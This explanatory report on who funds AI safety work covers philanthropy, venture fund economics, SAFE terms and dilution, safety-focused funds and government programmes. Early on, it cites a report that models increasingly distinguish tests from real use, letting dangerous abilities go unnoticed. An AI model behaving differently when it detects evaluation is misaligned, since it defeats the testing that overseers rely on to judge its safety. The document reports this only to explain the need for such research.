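# Venture capital and government programmes as sources of AI safety funding

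## Who pays for AI safety work, and why markets pay too little for it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through accidents, misuse or systems acting against their developers' intentions. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make systems reliably do what people intend. Philanthropists and AI developers long paid for most of this work. Venture funds and governments have since begun to fund it too. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, while governments pay for research through grants, directed programmes and prizes.

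Testing a model before its release is a typical piece of safety work, for instance to find out whether it would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies could not rule this out in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. It also says that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Such testing is safety work in the wide sense, while training a model to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it is alignment. Both take researchers, computing power and time, and someone has to pay for these before anybody knows whether the method works.

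### Grants and equity

A grant recipient promises to carry out research, training or some other activity and to account for the money, but does not repay it or give the funder equity. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its backers during 2025 included the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If an AI company makes a large profit from one of FAR.AI's results, these funders receive none of it.

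Equity investors buy part of a company. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion, according to *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026). The investors got between 6 and 7 per cent of the company, depending on whether the $965 billion valuation already included their money. Anthropic never has to repay the $65 billion. The investors instead own a claim on its future profits, which they can sell for whatever a buyer will offer. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). On paper, the May investors' stake had risen in value by roughly half in six months, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

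A grantmaker gets what it paid for when safety work is done well, but a shareholder needs the company to earn money, and good safety work helps with that only to the extent that customers pay for it.

Philanthropists can also buy equity. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform, reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. It does this so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect.

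### Why companies do too little safety research

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) do too little safety research, partly because of upfront fixed costs and spillovers, which are benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for a form of compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the remedy, but his diagnosis is ordinary economics.

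Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better method of testing models costs $10 million to develop and would save its developer $4 million in failures and repairs. Three rivals could copy it from the published paper and save $4 million each, and people outside the industry would avoid $20 million in harm. The method is worth $36 million in total, but the developer that pays for it loses $6 million. Keeping the method secret would not reduce that loss, because the developer would still save only $4 million, and nobody else would benefit. Each of the four companies does best if one of the others pays.

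The four could split the cost at $2.5 million each, and each would gain more than it spent. Developers have tried something similar through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Developers also pay for their own safety teams, which the fund's total does not include, but $10 million is tiny for an industry in which one company can raise $65 billion in a single round.

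The $20 million of harm to outsiders is a separate problem, and it would remain even if one company owned the whole industry. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure in which companies neither measure their own risks properly nor pay for the harm they impose on others. They write the value of an AI investment to a firm as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

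where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the return that the firm expects on average, σ(X) the spread of possible returns and λ the strength of the firm's dislike of uncertainty. Every term concerns the firm's own money. A harm to strangers lowers RAV only if a court, a regulator or an angry customer sends the firm the bill.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. The company's own expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A developer worth a trillion dollars is much harder to bankrupt, so this problem mainly concerns smaller firms and extremely large harms.

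One response is to make companies bear the financial cost of the harm they cause and leave the research to them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues favour doing this through insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence, but concede that market forces alone may not protect society. Such measures would address the harm to outsiders but do much less about copying. A company liable for all the damage it caused would have more reason to want a better safety test, but would still prefer to copy one that a rival had developed. That is the case for paying for the research from outside the market and letting everyone use the results.

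The argument that markets pay too little for AI safety work supports non-commercial funding in general, whether it comes from philanthropists or governments. Taxation makes the people who benefit contribute, whereas donors can wait for other donors to give. But a national government also has a reason to underspend, because it pays the full cost of research that benefits the whole world. The argument also doesn't show that officials will pick good projects, or that their money will have additionality, meaning that it makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it.

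The case for public money is weaker when a product's buyer gets the benefit. If a bank's customer-service chatbot gives false advice, the bank loses customers, so it has a reason to buy a test of the chatbot before launch. A company can sell that test and raise equity on the strength of its sales. A subsidy would mostly pay for a test the bank would have bought anyway. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's users, where market forces add to the pressure of liability, from catastrophes that hurt everyone else, where market forces do little. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that worry about risk keeps large firms from adopting AI at all, and they cite a projection that reducing AI risk could be a $276 billion market by 2030. The projection doesn't measure present sales, but it suggests why investors take an interest.

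The line is not perfectly clear, because the same test might reveal a flaw in the underlying model, which thousands of other firms use. The bank has no particular reason to tell them.

### How much money there is

Philanthropy built much of the field. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how small early projects were. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project, a summer programme to train software engineers for the field. The first cohort of what became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now takes cohorts of around 100.

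The sums have since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. As recently as March, a letter from its CEO had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

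Anyone who compares these figures with others should check the definitions. For 2025 alone there are at least three:

- $157 million for technical AI safety research only, in the CEO's letter
- $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, in the September post
- $409 million in Manifund's bulletin, which adds up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally

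All three count promised funding, some of it spread over several years. The September post mentions $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

Manifund lists thirteen funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72 per cent to 54 per cent. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses, some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and a few of the sums include other causes. The fall in Coefficient's share also makes the field look less dependent on Moskovitz than it is, since he provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026.

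AI safety lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the fortune of the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed with it. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled reference page, says the collapse removed a significant planned source of funding, which other donors have only partly replaced. The head of one charity with ties to the same donors told the Associated Press that they had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

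The next wave of donors may come from AI companies, where the potential sums are very large but much less certain. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. At the price of the November share sale, it was worth $112 billion. Part of that rise probably reflects better information about what the founders own, since NDTV put each stake below 1 per cent after the May round, while the November figure implies more than 1 per cent. Nobody had given anything more in the meantime. Canelakes notes that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have yet to settle the recipients, amounts or timing.

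Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, into a Public Benefit Fund. Because the company owns the fund outright, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year, unlike a foundation, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the developer of ChatGPT, held a stake valued at about $130 billion in 2025. According to a press report that Manifund cites, the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September 2026, or about 0.15 per cent of the stake's 2025 value.

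None of these holdings is reserved for AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) starts from her estimate of about $370 billion in underlying assets and asks how much would be left for safety after owners manage to sell their shares, decide to pay out the money and choose among causes. Wealth that may be given away someday should not be counted together with annual grants.

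Venture investment in AI is much larger than the grants, but most of it pays for building and selling AI. Anthropic's May round alone raised about 35 times what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in all of 2026. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts investment in companies that sell safety itself at about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025. These figures are a market-research vendor's unverified count and depend on which companies the vendor regards as safety companies. The similarity between the 2025 figure and Manifund's total for philanthropy means little, because the investment bought shares while the philanthropy mostly paid for research.

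Individual public programmes look small beside either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a pool of over £27 million for its Alignment Project, including money from companies and philanthropists. Coefficient's $160 million grant to one new alignment organisation, Resolution, is several times larger. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year's work. The comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because it mixes a pool, single awards and a funder's annual commitments. It also leaves out what governments spend on their own safety staff.

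These sources differ in speed and terms as well as size. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, and its typical grant now needs the active agreement of only two people. Few public bodies could approve money this way, and no venture fund would want to give it as a grant.

| Source | Who decides | What the recipient owes | What the funder expects back |
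|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor, or staff who act for the donor | The agreed work and a report on it | No money; a lower risk of harm |
| Venture capital | The fund's managers | Shares in the company, and often a say in major decisions | Several times the investment if the company succeeds |
| Government | Officials, usually with expert reviewers, within a public budget | The agreed work, accounts of the spending and often published results | Usually no money; knowledge or tools for public use |

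## How a venture fund makes money, and what it needs from a safety company

A venture fund makes money when somebody buys its shares in a company for more than the fund paid. Most of the companies in a typical fund fail or barely return the money invested in them, so the few successes have to be very large. This limits the kinds of safety work a fund can pay for.

### The life of a fund

The investors in a fund, its limited partners, are typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. They commit a sum at the start and pay it in instalments when the fund's managers, the general partners, ask for it. The managers choose the companies and also invest some of their own money. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) reports that the managers' median contribution is 1.7 per cent of the fund, based on funds that use the software company Carta for administration.

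Managers make most of their investments early. Most of the recent generations of funds had invested around 80 per cent of their money after nearly four years, although funds started in 2022 had invested only 67 per cent. After that, managers mostly support the companies and look for a way to sell. The fund gets cash when another business buys one of its companies, or when a company floats on a stock exchange. Funds usually have ten years to return the proceeds, with some leeway to extend, as Nanda (2020) explains in *Financing "Tough Tech" Innovation*, a chapter on why venture capital suits some technologies badly. The chapter does not discuss AI safety, but much of its analysis applies.

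Managers earn an annual fee and a share of the profit. Shad and Dowd found that the median terms are still the traditional 2 per cent fee while the fund is investing and 20 per cent of the profit.

The managers collect the fee whether or not the fund does well. A $5 million fund generates $100,000 a year in fees, barely enough to pay one person, while a $500 million fund generates $10 million. Managers therefore have a reason to raise larger funds, but a larger fund must make bigger investments, or many more of them, and needs bigger successes. Both are difficult in a market as small as AI safety.

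### Why a few companies must earn so much

A hypothetical $30 million fund whose managers charge 2 per cent a year for ten years would pay $6 million in fees, leaving $24 million to invest. This slightly overstates the fees, because many funds charge less in their later years, but it also leaves out running costs such as lawyers and accountants. Shad and Dowd put these at about 3.4 per cent of the fund over the first five years for funds of $1 million to $10 million, and 1 per cent for funds above $100 million.

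Suppose the partners hope to triple their money, to $90 million. If the fund collects X million dollars in all, they get back their $30 million and 80 per cent of the profit:

30 + 0.8 × (X − 30) = 90

So X is 105. The fund has to turn $24 million of investments into $105 million, of which the managers keep $15 million. Tripling the partners' money over ten years works out at about 11.6 per cent a year if it all goes in on the first day and comes back on the last. The annual rate is higher in practice, since partners pay in gradually and get some money back sooner.

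Suppose the managers write 30 cheques of $800,000 each. Twenty companies return nothing, and seven return only the $800,000 invested in them, which brings in $5.6 million. The last three must return the other $99.4 million, or about $33 million each, which is 41 times the amount invested in each.

The same 30 companies would have to do the following for less ambitious partners:

| Partners' goal | Fund must collect | Each of the three successes must return |
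|---|---|---|
| Get their money back | $30 million | 10 times its cheque |
| Double it | $67.5 million | 26 times |
| Triple it | $105 million | 41 times |

Investors who accept a lower return for a social purpose make the fund managers' job easier, but the fund still needs a few companies to do extremely well.

The failure rate in this example is invented but plausible. Nanda says that more than half of the investments made by even the most successful venture capitalists fail entirely, and that one or two produce most of the return. If two of the three successes returned only the money invested in them, the third would have to return about 122 times its investment.

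This arithmetic makes managers indifferent to companies that would reliably double in value, though most people would consider them good investments. If all 30 companies doubled in value, the fund would collect $48 million and the partners would receive $44.4 million, about half of what they hoped for. A 5 per cent chance of a 41-fold return is worth slightly more on average than a certain doubling. Managers therefore care more about how large a company could become than about whether it will survive.

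Most funds do not triple their partners' money, at least not quickly. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that the median fund started in 2019 stood at 1.33 times what its partners had paid in, counting both cash already paid out and the estimated value of unsold shares. The multiple was 1.9 at the 75th percentile and 3.01 at the 90th, so differences between funds are largest near the top. These multiples will probably rise as the funds age. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* predicts that many funds raised since 2017 will eventually reach three times, and that many will not.

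Estimated values also differ from cash paid out. By the end of March 2026, fewer than one in five funds started in 2017 and 2018 had paid back as much as their partners put in, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026).

### What $100,000 buys

The Safe AI Fund is a small fund for start-ups working on AI safety and security. Geoff Ralston founded it after running Y Combinator, which trains and invests in young companies. Its standard offer is $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, as McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*.

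A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, lets an investor pay now and receive shares later, when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The two sides do not have to agree on what the company is worth today, which is hard to say when it consists of two founders and a prototype. The cap limits the price the investor will pay. If the later round values the company at $50 million, a SAFE with a $10 million cap still converts as though the company were worth $10 million. Under Y Combinator's standard terms, the investor's stake is the amount paid divided by the cap, as Y Combinator's *The SAFE* explains:

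$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

This rule applies to a "post-money" cap, which counts the SAFE money as part of the $10 million. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, describes the Safe AI Fund's cap as post-money. With a pre-money cap, the stake would be slightly under 1 per cent, or smaller still if the company had sold other SAFEs.

The $10 million is the cap on each company's valuation, though some summaries of the launch mistake it for the size of the fund. Ralston declined to tell McKay how much money the fund has.

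The 1 per cent does not last, because every later round brings new shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 more, the new investors own 20 per cent of it and everyone else's percentage falls by a fifth. After three such rounds the fund holds

1% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512%

To get back ten times its $100,000, the fund needs this stake to be worth $1 million, which means the whole company must be worth about $195 million. For the 41-fold return in the earlier example, the company would have to be worth about $810 million.

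Recent rounds have diluted earlier investors a little less than this. Walker (2026), in *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds*, gives medians for software companies in the first half of 2026: 18 per cent in the seed round, 18 per cent in the next round (Series A) and 12 per cent in the one after (Series B). A company that followed these medians would do well by the Safe AI Fund on paper:

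| Round | Median valuation | Fund's stake afterwards | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $24.3 million | 0.82% | $0.20 million |
| Series A | $80 million | 0.67% | $0.54 million |
| Series B | $191 million | 0.59% | $1.13 million |

The fund would have made eleven times its money by Series B, but it might not be able to sell at that price. The medians also describe different companies at each stage, and the last row leaves out companies that never raised a Series B. Walker's *Why Seed Round Dilution Is Falling for Founders* (2026) points out that such figures omit the smaller fundraisings between the main rounds, so actual dilution tends to be higher. An investor can keep its percentage by buying part of every new round, but that costs far more than $100,000.

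The hypothetical $30 million fund has a harder task, because it invests more in each company, at a higher valuation. At the median seed valuation, its $800,000 buys 3.3 per cent of a company, which falls to about 2.4 per cent after Series A and B. For that stake to be worth $33 million, the company must be worth about $1.4 billion. The fund needs three of its 30 companies to reach that size.

A SAFE is also designed for a company whose owners want it to keep growing. The SAFE carries no interest and has no repayment date. An auditing firm with fifteen staff might test AI systems for hospitals, make a steady profit and never need another investor. If the owners sell it for $10 million, the Safe AI Fund gets its $100,000 back. If they neither sell it nor raise more money, the fund may get nothing, even if the firm's audits do a lot of good.

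### Safety work that cannot produce such returns

Nanda describes each round of funding as an experiment. Investors put in a little money, see whether the company reaches a milestone, and decide whether to put in more. They prefer companies whose first experiments are cheap and informative, and the milestone they care about most is showing that customers want the product. Ralston writes in *Accelerating Safely* that he will help founders "make something their customers want", and *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists help with closing a seed round.

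Research without a product never reaches that milestone. A group might spend three years finding out why models behave differently when they recognise a test, and publish an excellent answer without ever having a customer. Investors would have learned nothing about whether the company could be worth $195 million. They would be right not to invest, even if the research was the most useful safety work of those years. Some researchers do find something to sell, but the fund then pays for the product and only as much research as the product needs.

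A tool may also have too few customers. Suppose buyers value a software company at ten times its annual sales. A company worth $195 million needs sales of $19.5 million a year. If it sells to 2,000 banks, insurers and hospitals, each has to pay a little under $10,000 a year. If it sells a tool for inspecting the inner workings of the most advanced models, it may have only five possible customers, and each has to pay $3.9 million. For a company worth $810 million, that rises to about $16 million per developer per year, and all five developers have their own safety teams who could try to build the tool themselves. Nanda points out that companies selling to a large, powerful customer find it hard to earn high margins.

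Heavy government involvement in a market puts investors off for similar reasons. Ralston's list of things he would like to fund includes early warning of new pathogens and tools to improve the alignment of advanced models, and both seem to face these problems. Alignment tools have a handful of obvious buyers, and the main buyer for pathogen warnings is probably the state. Either could still work as a business, but the founders would need a good answer to who else would pay.

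Other safety work succeeds by being free. A safety test is most useful when every developer runs the same one and outsiders can check the results, so charging for it or keeping the method secret makes it less useful. The same is true of a shared database of AI accidents. Companies can sometimes give software away and charge for running it or for support, so openness alone does not rule out venture money. Raising it is harder when there is nothing left to charge for, or when rivals who didn't pay for the research can offer the same support.

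Governments can make some of this work more attractive to investors. Nanda credits the US government with virtually eliminating market risk for early semiconductor companies by being a key early customer. Nanda also credits the Department of Energy's small-business grants with substantially raising start-ups' odds of attracting venture capital, because the grants paid for prototypes. Early government purchases and prototype grants would plausibly help a company that sells, say, pathogen detection, but they do little for research that doesn't lead to a product. Nanda calls the broader record of government efforts to promote entrepreneurship and venture capital "mixed at best".

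### Ten years is a long time in AI

Some people who work on AI expect systems that outperform humans at most intellectual work within a few years, while others expect them to take decades. A fund that starts in 2027 will make most of its investments by about 2031 and run until 2037 or later. If the shorter forecasts are right, the systems that the fund's companies are supposed to make safe will arrive in the first half of the fund's life.

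Venture capital can still fund safety work soon after a fund is raised. Carta's figures to March 2026 show that funds raised in 2025 had already invested about 35 per cent of their capital, and a start-up usually spends a first cheque within a year or two. But payouts come late, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to invest in safety companies now and spend the profits on safety research. By July 2026 the median fund from 2017 had paid out only 34 cents for every dollar its partners had put in, according to AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026). A safety company that a large developer wanted to buy could pay out much sooner, but a donor who expects advanced AI by 2030 would do better to make a grant today than to count on such a sale.

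Short forecasts also affect which companies look attractive. A product that catches the mistakes of today's chatbots can find customers now, but the next few generations of models may make it obsolete before the fund can sell its shares. A product for much more capable systems might be what people need in 2030, but it has few customers now, so the company cannot show investors much demand. Managers can look for companies that sell something today and can adapt it as models improve, though this is hard for a young company.

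## Venture funds that invest for AI safety

A safety-focused fund is a venture fund whose stated aims include reducing risk from AI, though its managers still have to make money for their partners. Halcyon, Juniper Ventures, the Safe AI Fund, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures all fit this description, but they differ a lot in what they count as safety.

### Halcyon: grants first, investments later

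Mike McCormick, a partner at the venture firm GPV, left in 2022 and began making grants in AI safety and biosecurity. He founded Halcyon in 2023, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. Halcyon was a nonprofit for its first years, then added a venture fund.

On The Delphi Podcast, Mike McCormick calls venture investment a "really narrow tool". People worried about powerful AI would also want to influence policy, pay for research, support nonprofits and inform the public, none of which produces shares that anyone can sell. He also disliked needing an investment committee's approval for each deal. He says winning over the founder was about 20 per cent of the work and winning over his colleagues was the other 80. At the time of the interview, he was Halcyon's only general partner. His advisers included people who lead alignment research at Anthropic and run cybersecurity at Google DeepMind,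 but he could invest without their agreement, which makes unusual investments easier to make and bad ones harder to stop.

Halcyon's nonprofit looks for people who have run companies, government departments or research groups, and helps them move into AI safety and security. It gives advice, holds retreats, starts organisations and sometimes gives career grants so that people can leave their jobs. Eric Ho was running another company when Halcyon offered grants to him and a colleague. They quit, met AI researchers at a Halcyon retreat and founded Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Halcyon's fund then invested in Goodfire's seed round. Most of the people Halcyon works with never take a grant, because many are already well off. McCormick thinks they come mainly for the network.

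When McCormick spoke to The Delphi Podcast, between a quarter and a third of the fund's investments had come through career grants. He may have known those founders for over a year before investing, which makes it easier to judge them, whereas other founders sometimes give an investor 48 hours to decide.

Donations also help the fund's investors. A charitable grant may persuade someone to start a company, the fund tries to be that company's first investor, and the donors get none of the investors' profit. Donors may be happy with this if the company would not have existed otherwise. Still, an organisation that owns a fund has some reason to steer people towards companies, even though McCormick says he doesn't care whether they start a company or a nonprofit.

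Halcyon's interests lean towards security. *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a page from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) programme, lists cyber defence, secure computing, monitoring of large computing clusters and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### What the other funds count as safety

Juniper Ventures, which launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in AI assurance, meaning products and services that test, monitor, certify or secure AI systems for those who build or use them. In MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, the firm also counts energy, hardware and physical networks as parts of assurance, along with data, model evaluations, guardrails, compliance, insurance and policy. Software that monitors a hospital's AI systems clearly fits this category, but it is much less clear why a company that supplies energy would.

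Most of the companies Juniper has backed are closer to the ordinary meaning of AI safety. The investor directory Superscout lists Goodfire and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company as Juniper investments. The latter certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

The Safe AI Fund uses an openly broad definition of AI safety. Besides security and alignment tools, Ralston would like to fund better forecasting, products that help consumers spot disinformation, and software for negotiating trade deals and treaties. Superscout lists AgentHub, which simulates and evaluates AI agents, among the fund's investments. AgentHub's connection to safety is direct, but negotiation software would improve safety only if better agreements made AI development less reckless and the software helped people who want such agreements more than people who want to exploit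 them. Both conditions could hold, but the software's sales would not show whether they do.

Ralston acknowledges in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some challenges demand public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

Lionheart Ventures, founded by the entrepreneur David Langer, invests in AI and in new mental health treatments such as psychedelic medicine. It argues that poor mental health affects people's ability to make wise collective decisions. Its portfolio includes the meditation app Calm and Anthropic. Whether investing in a frontier developer such as Anthropic reduces risk is much disputed in AI safety, but Lionheart's partners gain from Anthropic's rise in value whether or not it does.

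Vishal Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, started Mythos Ventures in 2023 with $14 million. Mythos Ventures published three things it looks for:

- a business that much more capable AI will not make obsolete
- a product at least ten times better than what existing companies offer
- a benefit to humanity, either from solving a social problem or from making civilisation more resilient to catastrophe

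The first criterion makes sense for a fund that invests for ten years while models improve every few months. Only the third concerns safety, and a company can meet it without working on AI risk. Mythos's first investments included a research assistant, a company that carves stone with robots and a property valuation business meant to support a land value tax. Mythos also promises to analyse AI risk before it invests. So it mostly tries to avoid adding risk through ordinary AI companies, whereas Juniper looks for companies whose product is supposed to reduce risk.

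A wide definition of AI safety makes the fund manager's job easier, because more companies qualify and some of them have large markets. But an investor who joins mainly to reduce AI risk can't tell from the fund's stated purpose how much of the money will go toward that goal.

Financial information about these funds is incomplete. Mythos announced its size, Ralston declined to give the Safe AI Fund's, and Superscout says that the size of Juniper's current fund is not public. The cheque sizes below come from Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023) for Mythos and from NFX's *Nick Fitz*, a profile of one of Juniper's founders, for Juniper. *Meet Our AI Partners*, a newsletter from Fifth Era, which invests in other people's funds, gives the investment stages for Halcyon and Lionheart.

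| Fund | Named investors | Stage and cheque | What it selects for | Help it offers companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | Fifth Era | Seed; wants to be the first investor | Founder's experience and motives | Introductions, retreats, advice |
| Juniper | DNV | Pre-seed and seed; $100,000 to $1.5 million, typically $500,000 | AI assurance | Possible later investment; DNV's expertise |
| Safe AI Fund | Undisclosed | Pre-seed and seed; $100,000 | Safety or security, with strict selection of people and ideas | Weekly office hours, coaching for Y Combinator applications, introductions |
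| Lionheart | Fifth Era | Seed | "Ethical" founders and multi-billion-dollar markets | Operating advice from its partners |
| Mythos | Metaplanet, Delphi Ventures and over 40 others | Seed; $100,000 to $1 million | The three criteria above | Advice on fundraising, product, safety and governance |

### Accelerators and family offices

An accelerator takes in a group of very young companies for a few months, gives them money and advice, and usually receives shares in return. Seldon Labs runs one in San Francisco for AI security and assurance. Its first group included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. It planned to take five to ten teams for the second group, from January to April 2026, and to help them choose a problem, find early customers and decide how to govern their companies.

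Seldon is a company and raised money for the second group by selling a stake in itself. It used a SAFE, as the Safe AI Fund does, and offered it through Manifund. Any return goes into the funder's Manifund balance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had separately given Seldon $53,000 without taking shares.

Catalyze Impact lets founders choose between a company and a nonprofit. This is valuable because an accelerator that makes its money from shares in companies has a reason to turn every good idea into a company, even ones that would work better as free research. Eleven organisations went through Catalyze's London programme in the winter of 2024/25, and several got their first money from funders in its network.

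The people in this small field know each other well. Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran is also a partner at Juniper, Juniper's Nick Fitz advises Seldon, and Juniper's second fund has invested in Workshop Labs. These connections can probably help a promising team get from its first workshop to its first investment quickly. But Juniper's decision to invest in a Seldon company is weaker evidence of quality than the same decision by an investor with no ties to Seldon.

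A family office manages one family's wealth and can combine grants with investments without raising a fund. The German technology investor Jan Beckers is committing €50 million over three to seven years to reducing risks from advanced AI. He started the GTR Foundation with his sister Lisa in 2023. The foundation can fund only nonprofit projects, but his family office, Ocean Investment, can support companies "if they make substantial contributions to reducing risk".

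The €50 million comes to €7 million to €17 million a year, and the announcement does not divide it between grants and investments. Beckers has no outside partners to repay, so he can accept a low return or wait twenty years. He can also change his mind more easily than a fund manager who has signed an agreement with investors.

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures. Manifund estimates that Macroscopic gave $30 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give $100 million in 2026. Manifund says Macroscopic also invests for profit in its areas of interest.

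### What the limited partners want

DNV, which sets standards and certifies products in safety-critical industries, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund after the two worked together for six months. Kaare Helle, DNV's venture director, says AI assurance is essential for using AI in high-risk environments.

DNV has a clear commercial interest in the fund. A certifier needs ways to inspect AI systems before it can sell certificates for them, and Juniper's companies build some of the tools. DNV gets an early look at those tools and can meet their makers before its competitors do, so the investment could benefit DNV even if the fund's financial return is poor. It would also create a mild conflict of interest if DNV ever had to judge a product from one of Juniper's companies, though DNV's indirect stake in each would be tiny.

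Fifth Era, which invests for returns, has committed money to eight AI venture funds, including Halcyon and Lionheart, and offers its own investors a share in hundreds of young AI companies. The newsletter praises Halcyon's safety work, but the strategy it promotes is "long-term value creation" from AI. McCormick, however, told The Delphi Podcast that all of Halcyon's limited partners were "super mission aligned". Both descriptions may be honest, since Fifth Era may have joined after the interview or its managers may care about safety, but Fifth Era still offered its own investors a way to profit from AI.

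This matters because partners in the same fund normally share its profits in proportion to what they put in. In the earlier example of a $30 million fund, tripling the partners' money required successes about four times as large as just returning it. A manager can't choose companies for both goals. A philanthropist who would accept just getting their money back has little influence on the fund's choices if the other partners expect to triple theirs. Philanthropists who want to use concessionary capital, which accepts a lower expected return for a social goal, would do better in a fund where every partner has agreed to it, or investing on their own like Beckers.

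A philanthropist would also judge success differently from an investor who wanted a return. Suppose a start-up develops a good way to stop AI agents from leaking private data, and then fails because every large developer copies it. The investor would have lost the whole investment, but the philanthropist would consider the money well spent because large developers now use the method.

Governments invest in private funds too, often for the sake of national security. The British firm Osney Capital has raised £60 million to invest in young cybersecurity companies. The public money comes from the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank and the fund's main early backer, through its Enterprise Capital Funds programme. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund for technologies useful to national security, has accredited Osney. NSSIF's *Osney Capital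 closes £60m oversubscribed debut fund, strengthening UK cyber innovation* mentions no NSSIF investment, so its backing seems to consist of approval and support.

Osney had made seven investments by the time it finished raising the fund, with cheques between £250,000 and £2.5 million. The investments cover areas such as AI security, detecting disinformation and protecting the software that companies get from suppliers. Osney is a cybersecurity fund and does not describe itself as working on AI safety, but a company that protects AI models from hackers could appeal to both Osney and Halcyon.

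NSSIF praises Osney for strengthening Britain's "sovereign cyber capability". In other words, the government wants British companies that can protect British systems, and it lets professional investors choose them. This arrangement suits products that a country wants under its own control better than it suits a safety test for every developer in the world, since most of the test's benefit would go abroad.

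State investment in an AI fund does not show that the fund focuses on safety. The British Business Bank has also invested in a $525 million general AI fund, alongside Singapore's state investor Temasek and two Canadian state-owned corporations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*).

### How funds check a company's mission

The simplest check is a list of investments the fund will not make. Ralston would refuse to back fully autonomous weapons, according to TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*. Some investors outside AI safety have put such rules in writing. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, which several other investment firms have adopted, includes a promise to avoid companies that would undermine the national security of "free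 and open societies".

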